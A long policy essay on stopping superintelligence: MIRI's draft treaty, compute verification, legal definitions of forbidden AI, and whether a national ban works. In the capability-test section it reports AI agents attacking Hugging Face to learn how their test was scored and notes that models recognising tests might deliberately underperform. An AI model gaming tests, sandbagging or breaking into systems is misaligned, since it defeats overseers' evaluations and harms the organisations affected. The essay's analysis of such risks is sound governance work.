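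South Africa's disarmament was also easier to verify because its government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites, but the agency learned of Iraq's secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Deleting models, dismantling clusters and ending research

A government that wanted to give up frontier AI could order its companies to delete their model weights, dismantle their chip clusters and stop their research. Other countries could check compliance with some of these orders much more easily than with the rest.

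Deletion is the hardest commitment to verify, because nobody can prove that no copy remains. In South Africa, uranium accounting put an upper limit on how many bombs the government could have hidden, because each bomb used material that the plant had to produce. No such limit applies to copies of a model file. A worldwide ban would also make cheating more tempting, because a hidden copy would remain among the world's most capable models until someone trained better ones.

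South Africa's nuclear disarmament suggests that governments unable to account for a model's weights could instead account for the chips needed to run it. Inspectors can count chips, watch their destruction, and ask staff, who would have legal protection, whether anyone kept a copy of the weights. These measures would make a hidden copy harder to use and riskier to keep, though they would not prove that the model was gone.

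Dismantling clusters would also lengthen what arms controllers call breakout time, the time a country needs to build a banned system after it decides to cheat. A country that switched off its data centres could resume training the same day. If it had instead destroyed its chips and chip factories, it might need a decade or more, but it would also have lost every harmless use of AI that depends on them.

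Inspectors can check a ban on research mainly by interviewing researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and suggests that a few hundred of them matter most. A government could interview them and track where they work. There is also a precedent for paying such experts. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow funded peaceful projects for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

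### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the most detailed proposal for an AI disarmament treaty. MIRI published it in November 2025, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. It sets three limits, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats:

- above 10^22 operations, a developer must report a training run and accept monitoring
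- above 10^23 operations, nobody may carry out further training of an existing model
- above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model at all

The last limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American superintelligence bill. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The drafters set the limit below the frontier to allow for better training methods. They also limited further training because many powerful models are already public. Governments cannot stop people from running these models but might stop anyone from improving them much.

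To train a model between the lowest and highest limits, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. A new international organization, the Coalition Technical Body, could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt narrow projects, such as medical software or self-driving cars.

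Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place and under private ownership. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

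| Cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard the drafters think it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

These times assume that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. The earlier figure of 4 × 10^14 was for more precise arithmetic. The largest clusters could break the limit within hours, so inspectors would have to monitor them continuously. The smallest would need two years, which the drafters consider impractical. But 16 chips would reach the limit on further training in 73 days, so a small group could illegally improve a downloaded model on a cluster that the agreement does not require anyone to register.

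The drafters cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. But the treaty did not come into force until 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. AI models would change radically during a similar delay of sixteen years.

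### Research, vetoes and force

The draft would also restrict designs for better AI chips, methods for training across many sites, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing.

Each country would have to write the necessary penalties into its own law, as the chemical weapons treaty requires. In the United States, such a law could fail in court, because a ban on publishing research is the part of any AI law most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. A treaty would not remove the problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. The drafters point to American law on nuclear secrets, which restricts information from the moment someone creates it, but acknowledge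 that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would supervise the agreement by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the compute limits immediately, much faster than a legislature could pass a new statute. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

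The draft gives a country only 24 hours to admit inspectors for a challenge inspection, much less than the chemical weapons treaty allows, but the council must first approve the inspection by consensus. This is a serious problem because either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The council would also need consensus to find that a member had broken the agreement.

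The two powers would therefore depend on their own intelligence agencies to detect each other's violations, and the draft obliges both to run independent verification efforts. If one of them had credible evidence of a superintelligence project, it could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facility. Other members would promise not to retaliate. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but an American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers even if China had promised not to retaliate.

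A member could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The drafters admit such terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and years of sanctions did not stop it from building bombs.

### What the drafters concede

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes its plan as technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but says that new AI capabilities or development methods could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist. The paper describes its numerical limits as best guesses. It estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips have already been smuggled into China, so even an honest Chinese government might struggle to register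 every cluster. Its greatest concern is secret state-run projects, because a government can obstruct the search for them.

The drafters also accept that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. A monitored data centre might appear to be answering customers' questions while its models design better training methods. In August 2025 the drafters thought models were not capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is now out of date, because in September 2026 Anthropic rated its Claude models as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. An agreement signed now would have to control how companies use models as well as how they train them, but the draft mainly controls training.

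In a talk summarised in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the plan's drafters, acknowledged that inspectors may find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The plan could also help authoritarian governments, since it would have them track researchers and gather computing power into fewer places. The drafters reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, countries would bear the burden of surveillance all that time before seeing the benefit.

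### Methods of verification and how ready they are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate chips, confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that a developer's test results are genuine. It uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for danger because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base an international rule on it directly.

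Governments could start looking for AI chips using existing methods. Sales records show who bought the chips, and satellites can detect a large data centre's cooling equipment, power lines and heat. An aluminium smelter uses a similar amount of electricity, but an inspector inside the building could immediately tell the two apart. Satellites are less effective at finding a site with only a few hundred chips, so investigators would depend more on sales records and informers.

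Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the computation the chips could have performed with the work the operator has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this "compute accounting", and it resembles the uranium balance in South Africa. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips can perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If the operator's records account for 95 per cent of that, the other 5 per cent is about 5 × 10^23 operations, five times MIRI's limit on further training. A small percentage error at a big site can therefore conceal a violation, as it can at a large plutonium plant.

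Inspectors would also need to know whether the declared work was genuine. They could rerun randomly chosen pieces of it on trusted machines and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the records were false and every false piece failed to match, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60). But two honest runs can give slightly different results, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors must allow for these differences without allowing so much that false records pass. They would also have to avoid learning military secrets or copying the company's model.

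Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical by connecting chips with slow cables and checking that nobody replaces them. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Better methods for distributed training would weaken this control, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A violator who defeats one layer may still be caught by another. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to break them. The report also looks at how to find hidden weaknesses planted in chips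 and how to protect whistleblowers from their own government, which matters most in countries where other states would have the least access.

Onni Aarne and colleagues suggested in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that robust versions of the chip-based methods would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones could be available in months. MIRI's drafters saw little progress in the following year and kept the same estimate. Nvidia's plan to make some foreign customers use its tracking software is a start, but software that deters a smuggler may not withstand a determined government. For now, an agreement would depend on inspectors inside data centres. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, MIRI's draft would require the operator to switch them off, which any inspector can verify.

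### What governments have agreed so far

No international agreement limits how much computation a country may use to train AI, or lets foreign inspectors into its data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered the other a way to verify this.

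After Trump's summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected a meeting by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and the channel, but said only that it respected the American wording. The name does not commit either country to any limit on superintelligence.

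The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

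Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no such federal law, though California requires developers to report incidents to a state office. A government cannot warn another about an accident that its companies have not disclosed, so even this modest agreement depends on domestic legislation.

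On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue now existed and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

MIRI expects countries to adopt its agreement in stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking chips and research at home. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most powerful systems and notify each other before major training runs. The September agreement covers part of the second stage, but neither government has promised to tell the other before it trains a more powerful model. Congress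 has not yet passed the chip-tracking bill that would help with the first stage.

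## How a law can define the system it forbids

A law against dangerous AI can define its target by the outcome a system could cause, by what the system can do in tests, or by its training compute. The British bill defines superintelligence by outcome, as power over the state, and defines its precursor skills by capability. The American bill uses outcome and capability for its permanent bans and compute for its pause. The EU's AI Act uses compute to identify the models to which its strictest duties apply.

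### Compute, capability and outcome

A developer can calculate a planned model's training compute before buying any chips, so its lawyers would know whether the American pause forbids the model. A prosecutor could prove a breach with invoices, electricity records and training logs, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

A compute threshold can stop harmless projects and miss dangerous ones, and it misses more dangerous ones every year as training methods improve. The statute also has to define how to count operations. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, stops, and later continues with another 9 × 10^24, the law should add the two runs together. It should also specify whether to count the operations another model used to generate the training data.

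If a law defines the forbidden system by its capabilities, a developer can discover whether a system has them only by testing it once training is under way. A prosecutor has to prove the test result and show that the test measures the ability named in the statute. The law can also cover useful systems, because most dangerous skills have legitimate uses, and it can miss a system whose abilities the testers failed to bring out.

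Under an outcome definition, a developer can be certain that a system is forbidden only after it has done the damage. Under the British bill, a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that a system could neutralise or circumvent the army, the police or another state authority, although it had never done so. The answer would depend on the state's defences as well as on the system. If a model could disable the police radio network, the same model might become legal after engineers repaired the network. The answer might also depend on how many copies the owner could run at once. The advantage of an outcome definition is that it describes what legislators fear, so a new training method cannot make it obsolete.

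### A lawyer's objection to outcome definitions

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, published on the internet forum LessWrong in September 2025, a corporate lawyer criticised proposals that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as whatever could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argued that such a rule cannot take effect until after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The forum user TsviBT had asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* how much of a problem the definition was, given that ordinary law is full of vague terms. The lawyer answered that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI.

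The lawyer also expected a ban to copy the AI Act by imposing fines after a violation. Companies would treat the fines as a business cost and, as multinationals do with tax, obey the letter of the law while avoiding perhaps 80 per cent of its intended effect. The lawyer proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for any developer whose system crosses a precise threshold in a precursor capability. These capabilities might include replicating without help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving systematically. Without such thresholds, policymakers would probably choose a compute limit because compute is easy to measure, and companies would design their models to get around it.

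The claim about timing is too strong, because a statute can punish people for having something that could cause harm, as laws on explosives do. The British definition covers a system that "can cause" serious damage, so a court could convict before any damage occurred if the prosecutor could prove what the system could do. The worry about fines also applies less to the two bills of 2026, which both provide for long prison sentences.

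The lawyer's nuclear examples are weaker than they look. Two of the precise limits that the post attributes to nuclear treaties, 8 kg of plutonium and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, are not treaty limits. The IAEA uses the 8 kg figure to plan inspections, and Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon, and it manages without a definition because governments broadly agree on what one is, which they do not for superintelligence.

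One commenter on *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* wanted legislators to start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as they learned more, since the danger and the industry's lobbying power might both grow while they waited. This is sensible for a pause or a licence, which officials can lift. It is harder to defend for a crime, because people might go to prison under a definition that legislators later found too broad.

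Another reader pointed out that most proposals already limit compute or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad and was mainly about how campaigners talk. A campaign can use a simple name and leave the details to the statute. For example, the American assault weapons ban of 1994 listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. But a different reader thought this law showed the danger of detailed lists, because it left more powerful hunting rifles legal and did little to reduce gun deaths.

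A stricter suggestion was to treat every system as AGI unless someone had verified that it was incapable. One critic replied that the same rule would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. Another comment suggested that the law could avoid this by clearing whole classes of objects, since nothing lighter than a kilogram or built to a design from 1925 is a nuclear weapon. A compute threshold similarly clears thousands of small AI models, although nobody knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AI. Presuming that systems are AGI would suit a regulator that approves models before release, but it would reverse the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

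One reader, a lawyer working in Tokyo, defended vague rules. According to the lawyer, Japan's tax authority keeps its rules ambiguous and publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not consider itself bound by an answer if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The American bill's new department could take the same approach when granting or withdrawing companies' charters, but could not safely do so when helping to send people to prison, because American criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids. The lawyer also feared that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

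### What precursor offences cost

Both bills address the timing problem by restricting steps towards superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a system could defeat the police. But the list of precursors has to match the danger. Out-Law quotes Alex Sobel, the British bill's sponsor, as telling MPs that superintelligence would be capable of "improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The draft published by ControlAI bans research into automated AI development, which covers self-improvement, but its four precursor skills include neither replication nor resistance to shutdown. The Home Secretary could add them with Parliament's approval.

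These offences are also very broad. The British draft penalises improvement, whatever level the system has reached. If a small company's model can break into none of 20 practice networks, the company commits an offence by deliberately training it until it can break into 3. A larger rival may keep running a model that could already break into 19 when the law took effect.

ControlAI's draft also does not specify what the improvement is measured against. Every new model starts as random numbers with no abilities, so any hacking skill it acquires is an improvement on its own earlier state. If the courts instead compared the new model with the best model on sale, the offence would cover far fewer developers. The draft would let the Home Secretary prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, which could settle the question, but would not require it.

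Read literally, the American ban on systems that can carry out unauthorised cyberattacks would cover a simple program that guesses weak passwords. The new department would have to set a minimum level for each dangerous characteristic and choose a test for it.

### What a capability test can prove

A test that is hard when legislators choose it may be useless soon after the law takes effect. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from professional competitions, appeared in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5 per cent of them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the exercises it was given, with up to 30 attempts at each. Once a model scores close to 100 per cent, the test cannot show whether a later model is better, so a prosecutor could not use it to prove a material improvement.

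A model's score also depends heavily on how the test is set up. The first Cybench score allowed one attempt and the second allowed 30. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. The same model could therefore be legal or illegal depending on how many attempts the test allows. A statute should allow many attempts in hacking tests, since a real attacker can usually keep trying. Testers also need to decide which tools a model may use and how many copies may work together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, and a test of a single agent might not have revealed what they could do as a group.

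Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. Newer models are probably better at this. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, which suggests that they knew they were being tested.

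A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless, while a high score is still good evidence that it has the ability being tested, so tests are more useful to a prosecutor than to a developer who wants to prove compliance. ControlAI's draft partly reflects this uncertainty by treating test results prescribed in regulations as evidence of improvement, but not as conclusive. Its secret inspections would keep the test questions out of the next model's training data, but could not stop a model from noticing that it was being tested.

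### One model under three laws

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026, using 100,000 chips for about 87 days. Without human help, the model can break into 15 of 20 practice networks, compared with 9 for the company's previous model. The new model is better than people at programming and hacking but not in most other fields. The company does not sell it, but its engineers use it to write and check software.

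The table assumes that both bills were already law when training began and that all the work took place in the country or union concerned. The British column follows ControlAI's May draft, and the American column is based on accounts of the bill by HK01, Tom's Guide and The Standard (2026).

| Question | British bill | American bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model itself illegal? | Probably not, since 15 practice networks do not prove power over the state | Probably, because it can carry out cyberattacks | No |
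| Was it illegal to train it? | Yes, if the company meant to improve its hacking or was reckless about the risk | Yes, because the pause applies from 10^25 operations | No |
| May the company use it internally? | Yes, unless the Home Secretary intervenes or the model does AI research without the required approval | Probably not | Yes, but probably with duties to test it, reduce its risks and protect it |
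| When could the company know? | At the start if it planned to improve hacking; otherwise after the first tests | Before training | Before training |
| What must the authorities prove? | Intent, or a substantial risk and recklessness | For the pause, the amount of compute and a reckless breach | A breach of duty, through intent or negligence |
| Maximum penalty | Life imprisonment | 20 years in prison | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

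The American bill is clearest about training, because the model used 30 times the threshold. It is less clear whether running the model inside the company counts as "deployment", but HK01 reports that the bill also bans possession of systems with the dangerous characteristics. The company might therefore have to remove the hacking ability even after the pause ended.

Suppose a competitor later produces a model with the same abilities using only 8 × 10^24 operations. The result under the British bill would not change. The American pause would no longer apply, although the ban on dangerous characteristics still would, and the European Commission would have to designate the model before the AI Act's strictest duties applied. If the company had instead spent its 3 × 10^26 operations on a model that only forecasts the weather, the British bill would not cover it and the AI Act would not treat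 it as a general-purpose model, but the American pause would still forbid it.

A higher threshold would spare some harmless projects. US Senator Hawley's bill on federal testing sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also provides for an alternate definition. But this weather model would exceed that threshold too. To exempt it, Congress would have to add a test of what a model is for or what it can do.

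### How other criminal laws define uncertain objects

Legislators have faced similar problems with germs, drugs and guns. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It doesn't list forbidden germs, because scientists could always find or create new ones. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 uses nearly the same words as the convention and sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to develop a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify hundreds of litres.

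A purpose test would not work as the main definition of forbidden AI, because developers nearly always have a peaceful purpose and supporters of a ban fear accidents as much as attacks. Under ControlAI's draft, good intentions are therefore no defence. A purpose test could still narrow the precursor offences. For example, Parliament could allow a licensed security company to train a hacking model for use on the networks of consenting clients.

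Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 uses something closer to an outcome definition. It bans the supply of substances that can affect a person's mental state, which is so broad that the Act needs exceptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. The law can work because chemists can test a substance safely in a laboratory before anyone takes it, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system could overpower a government.

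American law defines a machine gun by its mechanism, as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that the owner knew the weapon could fire this way. Bump stocks are devices that let an ordinary semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Court ruled that the definition did not cover them because the trigger still moves for every shot. An AI company would look for the same kind of gap in a precise capability threshold.

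The United States regulates dangerous germs in two ways. Laboratories must register if they hold any pathogen on an official list, whatever their purpose, and it is a separate crime to develop or keep germs for use as a weapon. An AI law could likewise require approval for every training run above a compute threshold, and punish developers who evade that requirement or conceal test results. Developers would know in advance how to comply. Regulators could use capability tests and predictions about outcomes to decide which models to approve, even when that evidence is too uncertain for a criminal conviction.

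## What one country's ban can achieve alone

A national ban leaves developers in other countries free to build the system it forbids, however carefully the ban is defined. Supporters of acting first expect other governments to follow, while opponents expect the work to move abroad and a rival to take the lead. They disagree about how much development would relocate, whether rivals would reciprocate, and how large the danger is.

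### The case for acting first

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues that a ban at home must come with a policy towards other countries. Countries with a ban would seek bilateral agreements with others, "backed by credible deterrence" and by the West's control over the chips that frontier training needs. He wants only "a coalition of strong countries", not a global regulator. He also rejects the slower pace that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for in September 2026, because he thinks a slower route to superintelligence would not reduce the risk of extinction.

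In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to prohibit it everywhere. He expects other states to join because none would gain from a technology that nobody can control. Browne points out that Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation and cannot defend the country against a superintelligence built abroad. A British ban alone could not do so either, so his argument depends on the coalition.

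A statute could help to build that coalition by showing that the government has already accepted the sacrifice it asks of others. A minister who asks other countries to stop while companies at home continue has little to offer. Britain passed its chemical weapons law before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. A ban would also create inspectors who know how to audit a training run, which an AI treaty would need. Britain can share some expertise without a ban, and 10 Downing Street has already offered other countries the institute's help. But inspectors with a legal right of entry would learn more than testers who need an invitation.

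*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to value that experience. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rival countries that must pay to monitor each other. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

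A national law also binds every developer in the country. In a second model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing with the same companies under a common limit on research. The companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field when they race, and 69 months under the common limit. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly. The same would probably be true of countries, so the model supports a national ban most clearly where several leading companies are under one government, as in the United States.

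In 1978 the United States set an encouraging precedent for acting first by banning most spray cans containing ozone-depleting chemicals. Nine years later, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase those chemicals out. By 1986 American manufacturers, who feared that stricter rules would apply only in the United States, supported international limits. AI companies under a ban might likewise lobby for foreign competitors to face one too. However, manufacturers could replace the chemicals, and no government thought the chemicals would decide which country led the world. New Zealand's nuclear ban is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state is known to have disarmed because of it.

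### The case against

Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, responded to the American superintelligence bill by saying that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower prices for families. He called many of the most dire risks "speculative" and wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. He also argued that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". The United States would then lose its lead, and the danger, if real, would remain.

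President Trump makes much the same argument about China. On 26 September 2026, he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" and said that those who wanted to slow it down were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He also opposed working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", but added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

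Opponents also fear that a ban would leave less careful developers with the most advanced systems. Gan finds that this can happen in a model where the leading country caps its own monthly risk while its rival races. The cap makes an accident in the leading country less likely but raises the risk for the world, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the rival catch up when systems are most dangerous. This result depends partly on the assumption that the rival learns about safety at half the leader's rate. China's AI rules do focus on content instead of dangerous capabilities, but the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 belonged to American companies.

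### How much work would move abroad

No country has yet banned frontier AI development, so nobody has observed how much of it would move abroad after a ban. When New York and Texas paused large data centres, developers could go to other states. Leaving the United States would be much harder because most of the equipment is there.

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China 15 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China owns about 11 per cent of AI computing capacity, measured by power consumption, and projects that Europe will have about 5 per cent in 2031. Leading models are even more concentrated. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China.

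If all the American work moved abroad, computing capacity in the rest of the world would have to quadruple to absorb it. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, quadrupling would take about 14 months. If a country with 3 per cent of global capacity banned frontier AI, the rest of the world could absorb its work by growing about 3 per cent, which would take nine days. A small country is therefore likely to lose a larger fraction of its frontier work than the United States would.

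The United States also has more ways to keep companies from leaving. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A statute could apply to these companies wherever they operate, much as chemical weapons laws apply to citizens abroad. The United States would also need export controls, because TSMC could otherwise sell foreign buyers the chips that American developers no longer wanted.

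Britain is more important to frontier AI than its share of computing power suggests, because Google DeepMind has researchers in London. But researchers can move more easily than data centres, and these could move to Google's offices in California.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a country hosts a share *s* of the world's frontier work, and a fraction *m* of that work moves abroad after a ban. The world total then falls by *s*(1 − *m*). The figures below are invented to show how this reduction depends on the country's size. The larger country resembles the United States, and the smaller one would be among Europe's more important hosts.

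| Fraction that moves abroad | World total falls by: country with 3% | World total falls by: country with 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 70% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 56% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 7% |

If half the work moved, the larger country's ban would have more than 20 times the effect of the smaller one's. Both effects would be temporary if development continued to grow elsewhere. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the world would make up a 35 per cent fall in a little over four months and a 1.5 per cent fall in about five days.

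The sum counts all frontier work as equally dangerous, although the danger depends mostly on the most advanced project and how carefully its developers work. If the work moved to a country with weaker rules, the total could fall while the risk rose. The sum also leaves out what foreign developers learn from the leader. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so a ban in the leading country would slow its rivals too.

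The largest omission is the ban's effect on other governments. If half the smaller country's frontier work moved abroad, its ban would directly reduce frontier work worldwide by 1.5 per cent. If the ban also raised the chance of a complete worldwide halt by 2 percentage points, that would add about 2 percentage points to the expected fall (0.02 × 98.5). For a country the size of Britain, even a slight influence on other governments could therefore matter more than the ban's direct effect. For the larger country, the same increase in the chance of a halt would add only 1.3 percentage points to a direct fall of 35 per cent.

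### Whether rivals would follow

Neither the United States nor China has promised to stop if the other does. Xi Jinping talks about cooperation much more than Trump does. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But he was asking countries to share open-source AI and help poorer ones build their own, which would spread the technology instead of restraining it. The two governments resumed official talks on AI in May for the first time since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, and have since agreed on a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

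Britain will also have to deal with an existing G20 agreement. According to Forkast, on 1 and 2 September 2026 all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. This makes it harder to form a coalition that would need inspectors in every member country.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a government would stop racing out of self-interest. It models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. The paper expresses the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning safely is good.

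Their formulas give the thresholds below for a winner-take-all contest in which both sides are fairly sure what it takes to win.

| State | Cost at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | Any cost | 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 | 16.8 |

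If two equal rivals both put the cost at 5, each would race unless it trusted the other to pause. A statute could create that trust by showing that a government had stopped. At a cost of 1, both would race whatever the other did, so a ban in one would only help the other.

A leader far ahead has much less to fear from pausing alone. Trump's claim that the United States is "leading by a lot" is therefore a weak reason to refuse a pause if the danger is real, although it is consistent with his view that the danger is a hoax. However, at a cost between 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

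The model supports a temporary pause better than a permanent ban. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually wins, so a pause in the model is a slower and safer way to build superintelligence. A country with a permanent ban would give up the prize for winning. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

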